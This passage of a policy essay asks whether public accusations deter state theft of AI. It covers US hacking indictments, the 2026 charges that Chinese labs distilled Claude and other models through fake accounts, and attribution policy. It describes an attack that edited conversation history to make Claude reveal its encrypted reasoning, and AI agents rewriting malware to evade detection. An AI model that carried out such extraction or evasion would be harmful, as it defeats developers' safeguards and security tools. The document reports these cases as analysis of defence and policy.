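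They also think accusations can do harm, because a government that announces a huge theft and then punishes nobody shows every other state that it can't or won't respond. The United States had regulations for sanctioning hackers from April 2015, but by the end of 2018 it hadn't used them against China for commercial theft. When officials proposed financial sanctions to go with the charges of December 2018, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin reportedly blocked them to protect trade talks.

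The Justice Department continued to bring charges, including against four Chinese officers in 2020 over the theft of personal data from the credit agency Equifax. Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers* called the indictments, taken alone, a "hopelessly anemic response" and repeated the argument that they had failed as a deterrent.

One defense of the charges is that they did deter theft, at least for a while. James Lewis, whom Goldsmith and Williams quote, said in November 2015 that the indictments had affected China more than anyone had hoped. The continued thefts don't quite refute his claim, because there might have been even more without the charges, but it is equally hard to confirm.

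The other reply is that the charges were never meant only to deter China's leaders. *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Bund, 2020) compares the charges of 2014 with those of 2020 and concludes that the United States had come to use them for several separate aims and for audiences beyond the Chinese leadership. The South China Morning Post read the charges of December 2018 partly as an attempt to build an international rule against state hacking of private companies. Goldsmith and Williams answer that a rule doesn't exist if states break it with little consequence. This objection is strong in the short run, but a government that wants such a rule has to start by naming the states that break it.

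*Persistent Enforcement* (2020) counts 23 further sets of charges, against people from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria, but that count doesn't show what hackers would have done without the charges. Nobody seems to have published a convincing estimate of how many thefts an indictment, a sanction or a public accusation prevents. Such an estimate would be hard to make because there are only a handful of accused states to compare, each facing different pressures, and the most important thefts might never come to light.

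### The accusations of 2026

The newer accusations concern distillation, which does not involve stealing weights. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The US government followed in April, when White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China of industrial-scale campaigns to steal AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, welcomed the public condemnation but didn't expect it to frighten Chinese labs. Kratsios later said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly used American models to build Kimi K3, a model that rivals those of OpenAI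 and Anthropic.

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named six companies in a joint advisory on the distillation of American AI models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports the allegation that Moonshot alone had distilled 18 American models. The agencies said the Chinese state probably knew about the distillation and tacitly encouraged it, but didn't direct it.

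Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. The ministry said that companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to hold back Chinese AI. The agencies accept that distillation is often legitimate but object to its covert use on a huge scale. CyberScoop notes that American AI companies face lawsuits for allegedly training on other people's work without permission, which makes it awkward for them to call distillation theft.

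These companies should be easier to deter than a military hacker because they sell products abroad, have investors, and make some models that are popular in the United States. WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened them with sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies.

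The threat may have been partly a bargaining position. The April accusation came shortly before President Trump's planned trip to Beijing, and the September advisory shortly before Xi's visit to the United States, as Anews' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of malicious copying of AI technology* (2026) points out. Accusations before a summit give a government something to trade, as they did in 2015. But a Chinese official who remembers 2018 might also expect the United States to drop the penalties to get a wider deal.

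### Did the copying stop?

The distillation continued after Anthropic's accusation in February. The daily averages below are based on the company's later counts, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
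| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

In February, MiniMax had accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, leaving about three million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together. Within six months of the accusation, those two had collected more than 35 million. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that it either had little fear of detection or expected to lose access soon.

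The counts come from Anthropic, cover different periods and include only what it detected. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that Anthropic told two senators in a letter that Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts from April to June. If this total and the one in the table were both complete, Alibaba would have collected at least 122 million exchanges in July alone. It seems at least as likely that Anthropic later found accounts it had missed. The table therefore shows that the copying continued on a large scale, but it is poor evidence of how fast it grew.

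All these counts also end before the advisory of 8 September, so they can't show whether an accusation by the government worked better than one by a company. Later counts will be hard to interpret because Anthropic changed its service shortly before the advisory. Claude's reasoning is valuable to distillers, so Anthropic encrypts it before sending it to customers, who return it with their next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers could edit the earlier part of the conversation to make Claude decrypt the reasoning and print it. For its newest models, Anthropic now rejects requests in which the earlier text has been changed. This check first applied to accounts opened from 31 August.

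In October Anthropic said that, in early results, its safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. This is the company's estimate of its own product, but the estimated effect is much larger than any that has been shown for an accusation, and the safeguards do not depend on Moonshot caring about its reputation.

### Attempts on the weights

Developers can count the millions of messages that distillers send, but there is no such count of attempts to steal weights. On 30 September Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their weights illegally, and for details of their defences (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). The companies didn't immediately comment,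 and no answers appear to be public.

Good answers would be useful even though they could cover only detected attempts. If five companies each reported dozens of attempts, that would show that the threat of exposure deters few thieves. If all five reported none, it would be unclear whether nobody had tried or nobody had noticed. Google's threat researchers did report in September that hackers increasingly target AI companies' models and source code.

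Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, went much further, saying on a podcast that he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports no evidence for this, and the light vetting Coxon criticized shows only that a spy could get in. His figure is a guess, though not an absurd one, since RAND's experts expected a leading state to succeed if it tried to plant a spy at a company with basic security. Even then, the spy might have no access to the weights.

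### What else an accusation can do

Attribution can help the owner of model weights even if it deters nobody. To expel a hacker, defenders need to know which accounts, machines and software he is using. Knowing which country he works for helps them guess what else he might have touched, and they can use that knowledge without making it public.

Sharing those details helps other victims, because an ally that runs the same software can search for the same intruder. In August 2025 CISA and its American and foreign partners published an advisory about Chinese state hackers that included steps for protecting networks. A year later, NSA (2026) helped publish a similar warning about a Chinese-linked group called QTFY.

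Public exposure forces hackers to replace their tools, but doing so is becoming easier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group with apparent links to Russian intelligence that used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malicious software and, if they did, to rewrite it until it went undetected. A government that publishes a group's tools may therefore disrupt it for a much shorter time than it could have in 2014.

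Just Security's *Disrupt, Don't Indict* argues that the United States should disrupt foreign state hackers instead of charging them. An operation against a hacker's servers also requires attribution, since hitting the wrong ones would harm an innocent owner. But it doesn't require proving a case in court, where prosecutors might have to reveal how the United States spies, a problem Goldsmith raised about the 2014 indictment.

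Sanctions need less proof than a trial, but they need a more specific target than "China". For example, Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* suggests that putting Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, on the Entity List would discourage American companies from using the model and might hurt the company enough to change its behaviour. But nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation. Proof that a model contained stolen weights would be much clearer, and a government could then warn companies and allies against using it.

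That proof would also help the original developer. If a foreign AI service runs on its stolen weights, the developer already knows much about what the model can do and which flaws it has, so it can tell its own government what to prepare for. To give that warning, the developer needs to know which model the thief has, but the hacker's identity hardly matters.

### When the state already has the weights

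A state that has copied a model's weights keeps them after a public accusation. A few of its officers can no longer travel safely, and its diplomats have to issue a denial. The state may also lose its access to the developer's network, which matters if it wants later models too, but the developer can cut off that access without accusing anyone.

If a company sells a stolen model, sanctions can cut it off from customers, banks and suppliers. An intelligence agency that runs the model on its own machines has less to lose because it has no customers. It may also prefer to keep the model secret, in which case the accuser has to prove the theft without examining the copy.

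The two sides also have less to negotiate about when a state has stolen model weights. In 2015 China could offer to hack fewer companies, and FireEye and others could check, at least roughly, whether it did. A state can't meaningfully return stolen weights, and nobody could verify that it had deleted every copy. The United States could offer to lift sanctions if the state stole nothing more, but the state would still have the model it took.

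A public accusation also has drawbacks for the accuser, who admits the loss, may reveal how it was discovered, and faces questions about what happens next. Actor attribution also requires proving the link to the state, which is difficult even with a named suspect in court, as Ding's acquittal on the espionage charges showed. A government with no penalty ready might do better to expel the intruder quietly and keep watching.

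A threat of punishment is most likely to work before the theft, when the state can still avoid the penalty by not stealing. Obama's 2015 threat of sanctions came early enough for China to avoid them, and it produced a promise that China kept only in part. A government could announce in advance what it would do to any company that used stolen weights, and developers could help by making their models easy to recognise. Even that threat may be too weak to deter a state that wants the weights for its army and expects to keep them hidden, which is why RAND's SL5 is designed to keep such a state out.
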